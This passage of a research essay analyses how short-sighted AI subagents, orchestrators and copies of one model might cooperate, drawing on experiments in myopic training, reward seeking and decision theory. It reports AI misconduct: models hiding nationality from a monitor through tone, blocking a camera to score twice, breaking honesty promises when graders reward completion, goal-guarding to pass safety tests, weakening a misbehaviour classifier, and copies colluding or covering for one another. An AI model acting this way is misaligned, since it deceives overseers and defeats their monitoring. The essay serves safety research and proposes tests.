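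The proof requires each agent to start by assigning some probability to the other's actual strategy, much as the reputation guarantee requires some probability on the commitment type. Kang also cites evidence that models' stated probabilities do not reliably match their choices. A subagent might therefore read a log correctly, predict an inspection and take the shortcut anyway.

Experiments show that more history can make models less cooperative. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, had two or three copies of the same model play one of four games for up to 500 rounds. They tested seven models and told them to aim for high total rewards, with a 99% chance of another round each time. What they varied was how many past rounds each player could see, from none to 80. These are some of the cooperation rates, in per cent:

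| Model and game | 0 rounds | 1 round | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47.4 | 99.1 | 92.1 | 23.4 | 20.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, public goods | 0.0 | 72.5 | 75.4 | 23.1 | 4.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B, trust game | 1.4 | 0.1 | 51.2 | 31.8 | 9.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods | 2.9 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Players who could see no history usually cooperated little, as the theory predicts. Seeing one or two past rounds often raised cooperation sharply. But in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as the visible history grew longer. By the researchers' count, it stayed at 95% or above in the other ten.

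Equilibrium theory does not explain the fall in cooperation, because a player who sees 80 rounds could always ignore all but the last two. Liu and colleagues think that an occasional defection provokes retaliation and that a long history keeps both in view for many rounds. When they paired players who saw 2 rounds with players who saw 80 in the trust game, the players who saw 80 cooperated less, by 28 percentage points for Llama-4-Scout.

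Their next experiment comes closest to the case of an orchestrator inventing its past. In the trust game, they kept the visible history at 80 rounds but replaced 78 of them with made-up rounds in which everyone had cooperated. Cooperation rose substantially in all five models they tested, and it rose less when they kept more of the real history. Prompt length stayed the same, so the content of the history caused the increase. Whoever writes the history can therefore change how these models behave, even if the events never happened.

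Written reasoning often made the decline in cooperation worse. In the game with the largest effect for Llama-3.3-70B, with 80 rounds visible, the model cooperated every time when it gave only its decision, but 6.9% of the time when it first wrote out its reasoning. After Mistral-7B was trained on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game, its cooperation with 80 rounds visible rose in all four games, from 34.8% to 100% in the trust game. But 98% of the examples ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned to cooperate more than it learned to look ahead.

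These players met the same partners in every round and were told to care about the total, so they were long-run players. The models were also fairly small open ones, well behind the best of 2026. The results are therefore weak evidence about how a current model with only one job to do would treat a log of an orchestrator's inspections. They still give a developer a reason to try a short log first, and Pei's result for a record of one round suggests that a short log would work almost as well as a longer one in at least some games.

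## Testing whether training produces short-run behaviour

The calculations about subagents rest on the best-response constraint, which holds only if a subagent ignores later rounds. Developers can try to achieve this with myopic training, which never credits an action for reward that comes after a set boundary, such as the end of an episode. They usually hope this will produce myopic motivation, meaning that the trained model itself doesn't care what happens after that boundary. Myopic training may or may not produce myopic motivation, and the two require different tests.

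### A prisoner's dilemma against one's own past

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built a small test of whether a training algorithm ignores the future when it is supposed to. An agent plays a prisoner's dilemma in which the other player is its own previous action. Its reward on each step is:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
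| **Defected on the last step** | −1/2 | −1 |
| **Cooperated on the last step** | 1/2 | 0 |

Whatever the agent did before, defecting raises its reward on the current step by 1/2 and lowers its reward on the next step by 1. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 per step, and one that always defects gets −1/2. A player who weights the next step's reward by δ does at least as well by cooperating if δ is at least 1/2, while a short-run player, whose δ is 0, defects. The researchers set the algorithm to count only the current step's reward. The algorithm passes if the agent mostly defects and fails if the agent mostly cooperates.

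Krueger and colleagues deliberately kept the game simple. The agent cannot see its previous action, and its whole policy is one number that sets how often it defects. In a realistic task, an agent might neglect the future only because it never discovered the later effects of its actions, and a more capable agent might behave quite differently. In this game the agent has almost nothing to discover, so cooperation should appear if training pushes towards it at all.

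Plain policy-gradient learning passed. Its agents learned to defect, in line with Carlsmith's analysis of the similar game between days.

### When selection favours cooperation

The result changed when the researchers added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the game. Every *T* steps, it overwrites the worst 20% of learners with copies of the best 20% and slightly changes settings such as the learning rate. Between replacements, each learner still trains only on the current step's reward. Even so, agents in large populations often ended up cooperating, especially when *T* was small.

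One reason is that selection covers a longer span than the learning inside it. Suppose the interval is two steps long and agents never change what they do. A lone cooperator among defectors gets −1 on the first step, because it follows a defection, and 0 on the second. The defectors get −1/2 on both steps. Population-based training compares the learners' rewards on the last step of the interval, so it copies the cooperator. A lone defector among cooperators gets 1/2 and then −1/2, so selection removes it.

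Krueger and colleagues checked this explanation by replacing population-based training with an outer algorithm that adjusted the agents to raise their total reward over the last *T* steps. Cooperation appeared only when *T* was greater than 1.

But population-based training also produced cooperation when *T* was 1, which a longer span cannot explain. The researchers suggest that selection was also responding to a correlation between an agent's current and previous actions. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the last step too, so it tends to be in a better position than one that defects. In their example, five agents are cooperating when one switches to defecting. It gets 1/2, and selection copies it over one of the others. On the next step it defects again, but because it now follows its own defection, it gets −1/2, less than the 0 that the cooperators get. Under the same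 selection rule, all five are cooperating again a few steps later.

### Why short-sighted Q-learning sometimes cooperates

Q-learning can pick up this correlation without any selection between learners. In this experiment, the agent took the action with the higher estimated average reward 90% of the time and chose at random otherwise. The researchers again set its discount factor to 0. In three of the five runs shown in the main text, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time.

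The agent does most of its cooperating during spells of cooperation, when cooperating gets it 0, and most of its defecting during spells of defection, when defecting gets it −1/2. During a cooperative spell, an occasional random defection earns 1/2 and raises the estimate for defecting. Once that estimate exceeds the one for cooperating, the agent starts to defect regularly. It then gets −1/2 repeatedly, the estimate drops, and it goes back to cooperating. If each action were instead equally likely to follow a cooperation or a defection, the estimates would be 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, and the agent would defect.

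A rough calculation, which ignores the step just after each switch, gives a balance point at which spells of defection take up about 6% of the time. At that point the agent cooperates on about 89% of steps, in line with what the researchers saw.

This result is more fragile than "three out of five" suggests. In a larger set of 30 runs, which includes those five, ten agents learned to cooperate most of the time. The researchers had given each agent an invented memory of defecting and getting −1/2, and had arranged for its first step to follow a cooperation. Without a start of this kind, the agents always learned to defect. Once established, though, cooperation could persist, and the researchers still saw it in runs of 50,000 steps.

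A related balance exists between separate learners. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) maps how two Q-learners' estimates change as they play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with each other. Along part of the line where cooperating and defecting have equal estimated value, learning pushes the estimates back towards the line from both sides.

None of these agents has a motive. One is a single number and another is a pair of averages, and neither represents the future. Cooperation in the test therefore shows that training can favour behaviour that brings later rewards, but not that the trained agent cares about those rewards. Some of the coordination that a developer might attribute to long-term aims could have this simpler cause.

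### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping. Several learners train at the same time, each in its own copy of the environment, and after every step each learner moves to the next copy. A learner that cooperates then helps whichever learner arrives next and gains nothing itself. Since selection compares learners with each other, helping a rival hurts the learner's own chance of being selected. The method needs more learners than steps between rounds of selection, because otherwise a learner could return to a copy in time to benefit from its own earlier cooperation.

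In the prisoner's dilemma, context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of plain policy-gradient learning in most versions of population-based training. It was less effective when populations were small and the intervals between selections were short. With ten learners and selection after every step, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. With Q-learning, swapping worked in every run.

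Population-based training failed a more complicated test, which simulated a news site where a recommender had to predict which article each visitor would click. Showing people an article made them more interested in articles of that type, and people who liked what they saw came back more often. The recommender could therefore improve its accuracy either by predicting better or by ending up with an audience that was easier to predict. Population-based training raised accuracy faster, but it also made readers' interests change faster and further. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, so weak learners might pass a test that stronger ones would fail.

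Context swapping made no clear difference to how much the audience changed. The researchers think the method does not suit this setting, because the copies of the site become different over time and what works for one audience is wrong for another. Coding agents would probably have the same problem, since a learner that has adapted to one project may be of little use in the next.

### From time steps to episodes

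The test measures what carries over from one time step to the next, but research on AI systems is usually concerned with episodes. The same game works if each episode counts as one step. Leaving a note in a shared folder, as in the earlier example, could be the cooperative move, provided the algorithm adds up reward separately for each episode.

The developer in Carlsmith's *StarCraft* example selects agents in the same way as population-based training, by keeping the one that does best in its last game.

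The correlation may matter less, depending on the algorithm. GRPO, a widely used method for training language models, has the model attempt the same task several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If every attempt starts with the same shared folder, all of them benefit equally from what earlier episodes left there. Defecting then still scores 1/2 more than cooperating within the group, so the correlation doesn't help cooperation. If the attempts start with different folders, their scores depend on what they inherited as well as what they did, and the correlation can matter again.

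With language models, context swapping has to be done between learners that train separately. Moving instances of one model between folders does not separate an instance from the results of its own policy, because the instances share the same weights and have much the same tendency to leave notes.

Unlike the agent in the test, language models can also read what they inherit. A model might leave notes only when it finds one, so a developer should test it in folders with and without notes. A single average across folders could obscure the fact that a model defects in most of them but cooperates reliably in a few.

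### Cutting credit between steps

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, used myopic training to prevent reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that the developer would not want. They were after hacks that take at least two steps, where an early action sets up a later one. Ordinary reinforcement learning can teach these because it credits the early action with the later reward. MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, credits each step only with

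reward for that step + approval for that step.

In MONA, the approval for each step is an overseer's judgement of how useful that step will be later. The model can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that look sensible to the overseer. If each step counts as a round, MONA trains the model as a short-run player whose payoff in each round includes the overseer's forecast.

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings. In each setting, both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether rewards from later steps counted towards earlier ones.

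In the first setting, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. An automatic judge scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but too simple, and so easy to pass. Its programs got a high measured reward but did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower but the programs were better. The pattern held across ten runs of each method.

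The same model also reviewed invented loan applications. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A model that conveyed nationality in the rewritten text without the monitor detecting it could therefore score higher than any model that left it out.

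Ordinary training taught the model to describe applicants of some nationalities in a more doubtful tone, and to read that tone when it made the decision. In one pair of applications that differed only in nationality, it described a Welsh teacher favourably but questioned the same finances for an English teacher. The monitor gave almost no penalties under either ordinary training or MONA. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, the ordinary model's accuracy fell sharply, which shows that its decisions depended on nationality. The MONA model's accuracy did not change, and it had reached about the best score possible without using nationality.

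The third setting was a simple grid in which an agent pushed blocks into a hole for 1 point each. A camera was supposed to end the episode after the first block, but the agent could block its view and score twice. The agent did not block the camera when it counted only the current step's reward and approval, but it learned to do so as the researchers let it count more future steps.

Even when no credit passed back from later steps, training produced long-run behaviour if the approval for a step depended on what happened later. In another version of the loan task, the researchers based approval for the rewritten application on the decision a frozen copy of the model then made. The model again learned to signal nationality through tone, because the frozen copy responded to it. A developer who scores an orchestrator's instructions by how well frozen subagents carry them out uses the same kind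 of reward.

MONA also does not rule out multi-step hacks in principle. A short-sighted agent may set one up by chance if the step with the highest immediate reward also prepares a hack. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than training that searches for hacks. Their method also does not prevent single-step hacks, and it excludes good plans that the overseer would not understand. In 2025 they advised against using it on the systems of the time, whose hacks developers could still detect and fix.

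These experiments are good evidence about what training reinforces, but weaker evidence about the trained model's goals. The researchers describe a MONA agent as not caring about reward from future actions, but they prove only that the training objective excludes that reward. They also accept that a model with its own character might pursue hacks that its training never encouraged.

### How long-term aims can survive short-sighted training

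A model usually has many dispositions before reinforcement learning starts, because it has already learned from human text and examples of good answers. Training on single-episode rewards removes an interest in later episodes only if that interest lowers the model's score in the current one.

A formula in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes this more precise. Under GRPO, each batch of training changes the strength of a behaviour by

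*c* × π × *A*,

where *c* is a constant that depends on the training recipe, π is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, and *A* is how much better than the rest of their group those attempts scored on average. Suppose a model sometimes leaves notes for later episodes:

- **If the notes cost it reward**, *A* is negative and training discourages them.
- **If they cost it nothing**, *A* is 0. Training leaves the habit alone, however much the notes affect later episodes.
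- **If they are rare**, the push is weak even when they are costly. A habit that appears in 1% of attempts gets a tenth of the push of an equally costly one that appears in 10%.

The report found that a model's behaviour just before reinforcement learning was a useful guide to its later behaviour, though a behaviour's frequency could still change dramatically. Predictions improved when they combined the starting frequency with the advantage that the reward gave the behaviour. A developer who wants short-run subagents should therefore measure, before reinforcement learning begins, how often the model favours later episodes and whether doing so ever reduces its reward.

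Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) takes up the same question more generally. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the paper tests it on several training set-ups. Such measurements can replace some of the guesswork about which traits will spread. But reward acts on what a model does, so it cannot by itself distinguish between aims that lead to the same behaviour, such as the short-term and long-term interest in gold coins that Carlsmith imagines.

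### Changing what a model believes about its grader

To tell apart motives that lead to the same behaviour, a test has to create a situation where they lead to different behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that may be trying to please their grader.

Researchers trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles, company memos and academic papers. One copy's documents implied that graders prefer one style of code and users prefer another, and the other copy's documents implied the reverse. Both copies then did ordinary coding tasks. If each copy wrote in the style its documents attributed to graders, the model was putting the grader first. The documents described what graders and users like but never how AI models respond, so the copies could not simply be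 imitating a model in the text.

The conflict between the grader's and the users' preferences matters because a model might otherwise assume that they want the same thing. In early experiments, the researchers taught models about one party's preference at a time, and the models often took it as a sign of what the others wanted. The researchers also avoided stating the preferences in a prompt, because capable models may recognise such a prompt as a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 recognised the test and gave the users what they wanted.

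To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b: one to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader, while conflicts between other parties showed little change. Another test made the model choose between keeping an explicit promise to be honest and breaking it to complete a task:

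| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when graders supposedly reward completion | Broke it when graders supposedly reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

So the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The later version's honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader rewarded. If an orchestrator's subagent tracks its grader this closely, it may behave well under a believable threat of inspection but stop when it thinks nobody is checking.

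In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the result with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The range of training tasks might explain the difference between o3 and Olmo 3, though neither experiment tested this. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to win out, because thinking about reward can help on many kinds of task.

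### A test for the horizon itself

A model that follows its grader may be either a short-run or a long-run player. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count a model as reward-seeking whether it seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its weights. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that a model might seek high reward on its current episode, reinforcement of each separate action, or deployment.

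Two further terms help here. An on-episode reward seeker wants reward on its current episode and nothing beyond it. A beyond-episode reward seeker wants reward for a wider self, such as every instance with the same weights. Their behaviour can match in the promise-breaking test and differ when reward now conflicts with something later:

| What the model wants | Does it follow the grader? | Would it give up reward now for a later gain? |
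|---|---|---|
| Reward on the current episode only | Yes | No |
| Reward for every instance with its weights | Yes | Yes, if the other instances gain more than it loses |
| To stay in deployment | Yes, if it thinks good scores will keep it there | Yes, if the sacrifice makes deployment more likely |

Only the on-episode reward seeker fits the definition of a short-run player. Either of the other two kinds of subagent might accept a rejection now in exchange for something later, in which case the orchestrator's inspections would deter it less than the calculations suggest.

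Invented documents could also test for this difference. Suppose leaving a note in a shared folder slightly lowers a model's score on its current task. One copy of the model learns from its documents that such notes raise the scores of later runs but annoy users. The other learns that the notes don't raise later scores but that users like them. An on-episode reward seeker should leave no notes in either case. A beyond-episode reward seeker should leave them in the first case, and a model that mainly wants to help its users should leave them in the second.

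Researchers using this design would have to check that the model remembers the documents while it works, since Højmark and colleagues found that recall was low in some of their settings. They would also have to vary how much the model gives up by leaving the note and how much later runs gain, because a model that gives up nothing for a small gain might give up a lot for a large one. And a model could leave notes without wanting later reward, if it reasons that its copies face the same choice and will probably decide as it does.

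## How copies of a short-sighted model might cooperate without later reward

A shop's customers are different people, so one customer's order tells us little about another's. But successive episodes of an AI model run the same weights, or nearly the same if training updates them in between. A model that cares only about its current episode may therefore expect its other episodes to choose as it does. If that expectation leads it to give up reward, we can no longer rely on the best-response constraint to predict its behaviour.

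### A button that costs the next episode

*Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay on short-sighted AI agents, presents a small game that isolates the problem. In each episode, an agent can press a button or leave it alone. Pressing adds 1 to its reward in the current episode and takes 10 off the reward in the next one. The agent's reward therefore depends on its own choice and the previous episode's:

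| | Presses now | Refrains now |
|---|---|---|
| **Previous episode pressed** | −9 | −10 |
| **Previous episode refrained** | 1 | 0 |

Pressing adds 1 to the payoff in either row, so a short-run player presses. If every episode presses, each one after the first gets −9, whereas each would get 0 if none pressed. A long-run player would gain 1 now but lose 10 in the next round, so it would refrain if δ is at least 0.1.

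The essay treats pressing as the safe choice because an agent that refrains gives up reward now to benefit a later episode. A model willing to do that might also behave well during training so that it can pursue other aims afterwards.

### The argument for refraining

Suppose the agent cares only about its current reward, but knows that the previous episode ran the same weights and faced the same choice. If it refrains, the previous episode probably refrained too, so the agent can expect a reward of 0. If it presses, the previous episode probably pressed too, so the agent can expect −9. Refraining looks better by 9 points, even though the agent gives no weight to the next episode. This reasoning is called superrationality.

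Refraining can look better to the agent even if its choice only loosely matches the previous episode's. Let *b* be how much the agent's own refraining raises its estimate of the probability that the previous episode refrained. Refraining gives up 1 and raises the expected reward by 10*b*, so it looks better whenever *b* is more than 0.1. An agent that sees a 60% chance of a match, whichever way it chooses, has a *b* of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and should refrain.

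Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, build a general theory on a number of this kind. In what they call a similarity equilibrium, no player expects to gain by changing strategy, on the assumption that the other player makes the same change with probability *b*. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation pays 5, mutual defection 1 and defecting against a cooperator 6, mutual cooperation meets this condition if

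5 ≥ 6(1 − *b*) + *b*, that is, when *b* ≥ 1/5.

The grim strategy required δ to be at least 1/5 in the same game. The thresholds match because replacing *b* with δ gives the condition for the grim strategy, so a player who expects to be matched can act like a patient one.

Sharing weights does not guarantee a high *b*. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so two runs can differ even with identical prompts, and an orchestrator's subagents often get different prompts. Cooperation depends on how much one run's choice reveals about another's.

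### The reply that the past is fixed

The previous episode is already over when the agent chooses, so the agent can't change whether that episode pressed the button. Pressing is worth 1 more whether or not it did. Causal decision theory ranks actions by their effects and therefore recommends pressing. Evidential decision theory ranks actions by how well things can be expected to go given that one takes them, and it recommends refraining. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, trace the dispute back to 1969 and note that philosophers have since proposed several other decision theories. They also point out that few humans ever face an exact copy of themselves, while people copy software all the time.

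The dispute matters less if the agent can see what the previous episode did. Its own choice then tells it nothing new about that episode, so evidential reasoning also recommends pressing. Reputation works only if short-run players can see the past, whereas this kind of cooperation depends on their not seeing it. A developer could therefore disrupt it by telling each episode what the last one chose. (Updateless decision theory is an exception. It picks the policy that would have looked best before the agent learned anything, and may still recommend refraining.)

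The argument can also fail if agents know their place in the sequence. The agent in the first episode has no predecessor, so it gains by pressing if it knows that it is first. The second agent can work this out and presses too, since its own choice is no longer evidence about the first agent's. The same reasoning applies to the third agent and each one after it. Cooperation therefore unravels forwards from a known first episode, rather than backwards from a known last round as in an ordinary repeated game. An agent that doesn't know its position can ignore the small chance that it is first.

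### What this could mean for an orchestrator

Correlated subagents could earn more points in the inspection game. An orchestrator prefers to accept work without inspecting it as long as fewer than a quarter of subagents take shortcuts. If subagents kept the rate just below that, an orchestrator that considered only the current job would never inspect. Each subagent would average nearly 0.75 × 7 + 0.25 × 10 = 7.75 points, compared with 7 in the ordinary single-job equilibrium.

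Ordinary short-run players cannot sustain this, because without inspections each would cheat every time. A subagent that reasons evidentially might hold back, because it would treat its own decision to cheat every time as evidence that earlier subagents had done the same and that the orchestrator was now inspecting.

An orchestrator that reliably inspects every job removes this temptation, because a shortcut then yields a payoff of 0 whatever the other subagents do. But correlated subagents might also carry out threats that short-run players never would, such as all doing bad work until the orchestrator relaxes its inspections. If there is good reason to expect such correlation, it is safer to recalculate the orchestrator's range of payoffs treating the subagents as a long-run player.

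### Not knowing which episode one is in

Uncertainty about which episode it is in can lead even a causal reasoner to refrain from pressing. *Open Problems with Myopia* changes the game so that each press takes 10 from every episode after number 1,000, instead of from the next one. If an agent thinks the probability that it is past number 1,000 is *p*, pressing changes its own expected reward by 1 − 10*p*, so it should refrain if *p* is more than 10%. This reasoning doesn't rely on correlation between copies, because the agent's press may reduce its own reward. In the original game, where a press always takes 10 from the next episode, this uncertainty alone gives the agent no reason to refrain.

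The essay's other example is a game between two short-sighted agents whose actions have a 50% chance of being swapped before the rewards are calculated. Without swaps, each agent gets 1 if both cooperate and −1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other gets −1. With the chance of a swap, each agent expects 0.5 when only one defects, the average of 2 and −1. Cooperating is then better whatever the other agent does, because the expected reward is 1 rather than 0.5 if the other cooperates, and 0.5 rather than −1 if the other defects.

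Such uncertainty can also help a developer. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine a regulator that wants to prevent trading agents from using a harmful strategy but can't easily detect it in the real market. The regulator runs copies of the agents in a simulated exchange, where the strategy is easier to spot, and fines them real money for using it. An agent that can't tell which exchange it is in may avoid the strategy in both.

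It is not obvious how an agent without memories should calculate *p*. Suppose there is an 85% chance that a series lasts 1,000 episodes and a 15% chance that it lasts 2,000. One method halves the 15%, because half the episodes of a long series come after number 1,000, which gives 7.5%. The other method gives more weight to long series, because they contain more episodes in which the agent could find itself, which gives 150/1,150, or about 13%. The 10% threshold lies between the two results.

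Philosophers disagree about which method is right, in a debate known as the Sleeping Beauty problem. Conitzer and Oesterheld report that, to a first approximation, the second method leads to good decisions with causal decision theory, and the first with evidential decision theory. A causal reasoner using 13% would refrain from pressing. An evidential reasoner using 7.5% would also refrain, because it would treat its own press as a sign that its copies press too, and each press adds to the loss.

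### How language models respond to similar players

Kundu and colleagues tested nine models in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. They told each model how similar it was to the other player, on a scale from 0% to 100%, and sampled ten decisions at each level. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

Six models went from always defecting at 0% similarity to always cooperating at 100%, with most of the change coming before 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level, often giving the causal argument that it had no control over the other player. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but never at 100%. When the researchers also named a test that the similarity score was supposedly based on, Haiku's cooperation rose steadily with the score.

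Many of the models seem to have thought they were serving their own interests. Nearly all of their written reasoning was about the model's own payoff, and very little was about the players' joint welfare. Superrational arguments became more common as the players became more similar, appearing in up to 96% of the reasoning.

Other results suggest that the models were partly responding to a label. Three of them sometimes cooperated when told that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Five models were told that the score came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses, and only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B generally treated it as meaningless. Even these two cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%. A model might therefore refrain from pressing the button because its prompt calls the other episodes "copies", even if it has no real evidence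 about what they do.

The pattern may become more common as models improve. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, which found that more capable models tended to give answers more favourable to evidential decision theory. But Kundu and colleagues mostly tested cheaper models, and a model's answers about decision theory may not match what it does when reward is at stake.

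Za, Panos and Čuhel, in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, studied whether models cooperate with copies of themselves because they are copies or because the models expect them to choose alike. Across more than 200,000 decisions by seven leading models, cooperation depended on the expected match in choices. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy. In these games at least, they acted more like superrational players than like players who count a copy's payoff as their own.

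### What training does to this reasoning

As in Carlsmith's game between days, policy-gradient training favours the choice that earns more reward in the current episode, which here is pressing, so it weakens whatever reasoning led the model to refrain. A reader commenting on *Open Problems with Myopia* concludes that current methods should teach reward-seeking models not to collude if developers train them in similar enough situations. Selection between whole policies could have the opposite effect. Some Q-learning agents also learn to cooperate with their past selves without the kind of reasoning that led the model to refrain.

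The proviso matters because most training episodes are isolated from each other. In those episodes, superrational and causal reasoners get the same reward, so training doesn't favour either. A few episodes with something like the button would only weakly reinforce pressing it.

Redwood Research also thinks the claim that reinforcement learning favours causal reasoners is fragile. Suppose some copies of a model help others seize control of the reward system, hoping for a share of the reward. A strictly causal reasoner that already has control gains nothing by sharing with its helpers, so they should not expect a share. But sharing would take almost nothing from it, so a slight concern for other copies, or a habit of honouring very good bargains, could be enough to make the arrangement work.

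*Open Problems with Myopia* suggests building agents with a "dumb decision theory". These agents would always defect against copies of themselves, never consider that they might be in a different episode from the one they seem to be in, and never turn themselves into another kind of agent. Causal decision theory meets some of these requirements but not the last, because a causal reasoner may see that it would do better in future by becoming an agent that cooperates with its copies. One commenter thought building agents with a dumb decision theory would be about as hard as giving them the right goals.

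### When a model cares about all its instances

A model might also refrain from pressing because it wants the next episode to go well. For a beyond-episode reward seeker that values reward equally for every instance with its weights, pressing gains 1 in this episode and loses 10 in the next, so it refrains regardless of what the previous instance did or what it believes about correlation. Such a model is a long-run player that acts through many short episodes.

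The essay *cooperation without kindness or strategy* illustrates the difference with two imprisoned monks. If both stay silent, each serves one year, and if both testify, each serves three. If only one testifies, he goes free and the other serves five. The monks feel nothing for each other and will never meet again, but each counts both sentences as his own. If the other monk stays silent, staying silent makes the total two years instead of five. If the other testifies, it makes the total five instead of six. Each monk therefore stays silent even if he knows that the other has betrayed him. Superrational reasoning would not recommend silence in that case.

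It is not yet known whether training produces on-episode or beyond-episode reward seekers. A model starts reinforcement learning with ideas about itself from earlier training. Human text tends to treat an AI model as a single thing with one name, and developers often train a consistent character across all conversations. When such a model begins to seek reward, it may seek it for everything that shares its name or weights. Weak evidence for this comes from a model that researchers had built to exploit flaws in its training tasks. When they asked it to write instructions for a classifier that detects such behaviour, it considered how to weaken the classifier, even though the classifier would not judge its current episode.

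Training discourages this wider interest if acting on it reduces the model's reward. For example, some developers train models to confess by giving them a separate reward after a task for an honest account of what they did. A beyond-episode reward seeker that had found a loophole might give up this reward and keep quiet so that later instances could keep using the loophole, while an on-episode reward seeker would confess. A similar conflict arises when several instances work on the same code and each is rewarded only for its own part, because time spent helping the others lowers an instance's score.

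Training many agents together therefore tends to favour on-episode reward seekers only if the agents get separate rewards. Redwood Research defines an episode as a set of actions that share a reward, even if spread over several transcripts. When every subagent receives the whole team's reward, as in Zarov and colleagues' system, a subagent loses no reward by helping a teammate, and training does not push it to care only about its own run. Such training may still discourage it from giving up its team's reward to benefit another team.

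A beyond-episode reward seeker might also protect its aims from training. It could act exactly like an on-episode reward seeker for as long as training lasts, so that the updates leave its wider interest alone. This is known as goal-guarding. Several considerations make it less likely:

- The model has to understand how training would change it, and plan around that.
- It may give itself away before it learns to hide, because training offers many easy chances to help another instance. A model that wanted paperclips would face no such temptation.
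- The two kinds of reward seeker want nearly the same thing, so a small change in what the model counts as "itself" could turn one into the other. Training might make that change before the model learns to guard its aims.
- A model that cares about other instances only over the next few hours has little reason to protect its aims for longer.

On the other hand, a reward seeker already tracks how people grade it, which is much of what goal-guarding requires. Developers may also accidentally favour goal-guarding models when choosing which to release. A goal-guarding model tries to pass their safety tests in order to be deployed, while an on-episode reward seeker has no reason to seek release. The reward seeker's aims may also change after release, for instance through notes passed from one instance to the next.

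Two AI safety researchers who weighed these arguments in 2026 gave tentative odds for models in the near future:

| Kind of reward seeker | Probability |
|---|---|
| On-episode | 55% |
| Beyond-episode, guarding its goals | 25% |
| Beyond-episode, not guarding its goals | 20% |

They leaned towards on-episode reward seekers because they doubted that near-future models would be good at goal-guarding, thought a model's idea of itself was easy to change, and expected some training episodes to affect one another. They also noted that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes expressed concern about a conversation ending, as if it identified with the single run.

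These figures are estimates based on judgement, and they apply only to models that seek reward in one of these three ways. By these figures, such a model has a 45% chance of being a long-run player, which is too high for a developer to rely on the best-response constraint without testing the model first.

### Telling the explanations apart

If a model refrains from pressing the button, that alone does not show why. Changing what it knows about the neighbouring episodes can help, since the possible explanations then predict different choices:

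| What the model knows | On-episode, causal reasoning | On-episode, evidential reasoning | Cares about all instances with its weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other episodes are copies, and their choices are hidden | Presses | Refrains | Refrains |
| The previous episode's choice | Presses | Presses | Refrains |
| It is the first episode | Presses | Presses | Refrains |
| The other episodes run a different model that usually chooses as it does | Presses | Refrains | Presses |

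The last row is closest to the comparison between copies and strangers by Za and colleagues. It also identifies an updateless reasoner, which might refrain in all four cases. A model that is simply considerate towards others, or that thinks its users would want it to refrain, might do the same. To rule out these two explanations, a researcher could make the later episode's gain something that users would dislike. The researcher should also tell the model clearly which episode it is in, except where the test requires hiding this, so that uncertainty about its position isn't mistaken for one of these motives.

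Monitoring is a more realistic test. Suppose one instance checks another's work for misconduct, gets reward for accurate reports, and knows that nobody will check its own work. It gains nothing in its current episode by covering for a copy, even if all its copies would do the same. Repeated cover-ups would therefore suggest that it cares about other instances, as long as it can recognise the misconduct and covers for copies more often than for other models.

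Redwood Research also proposes "honest tests", in which developers give a model real control over its own reward inside a sealed-off environment. An on-episode reward seeker should set its reward to the maximum, even if it knows the developers will then decide not to release it. A model that wants later instances to get reward may hold back so that developers will still release it. But an on-episode reward seeker may also hold back if it doesn't believe the offer, so developers would first have to earn a reputation for keeping their word.

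## How notes, outside payers and developers can link separate episodes

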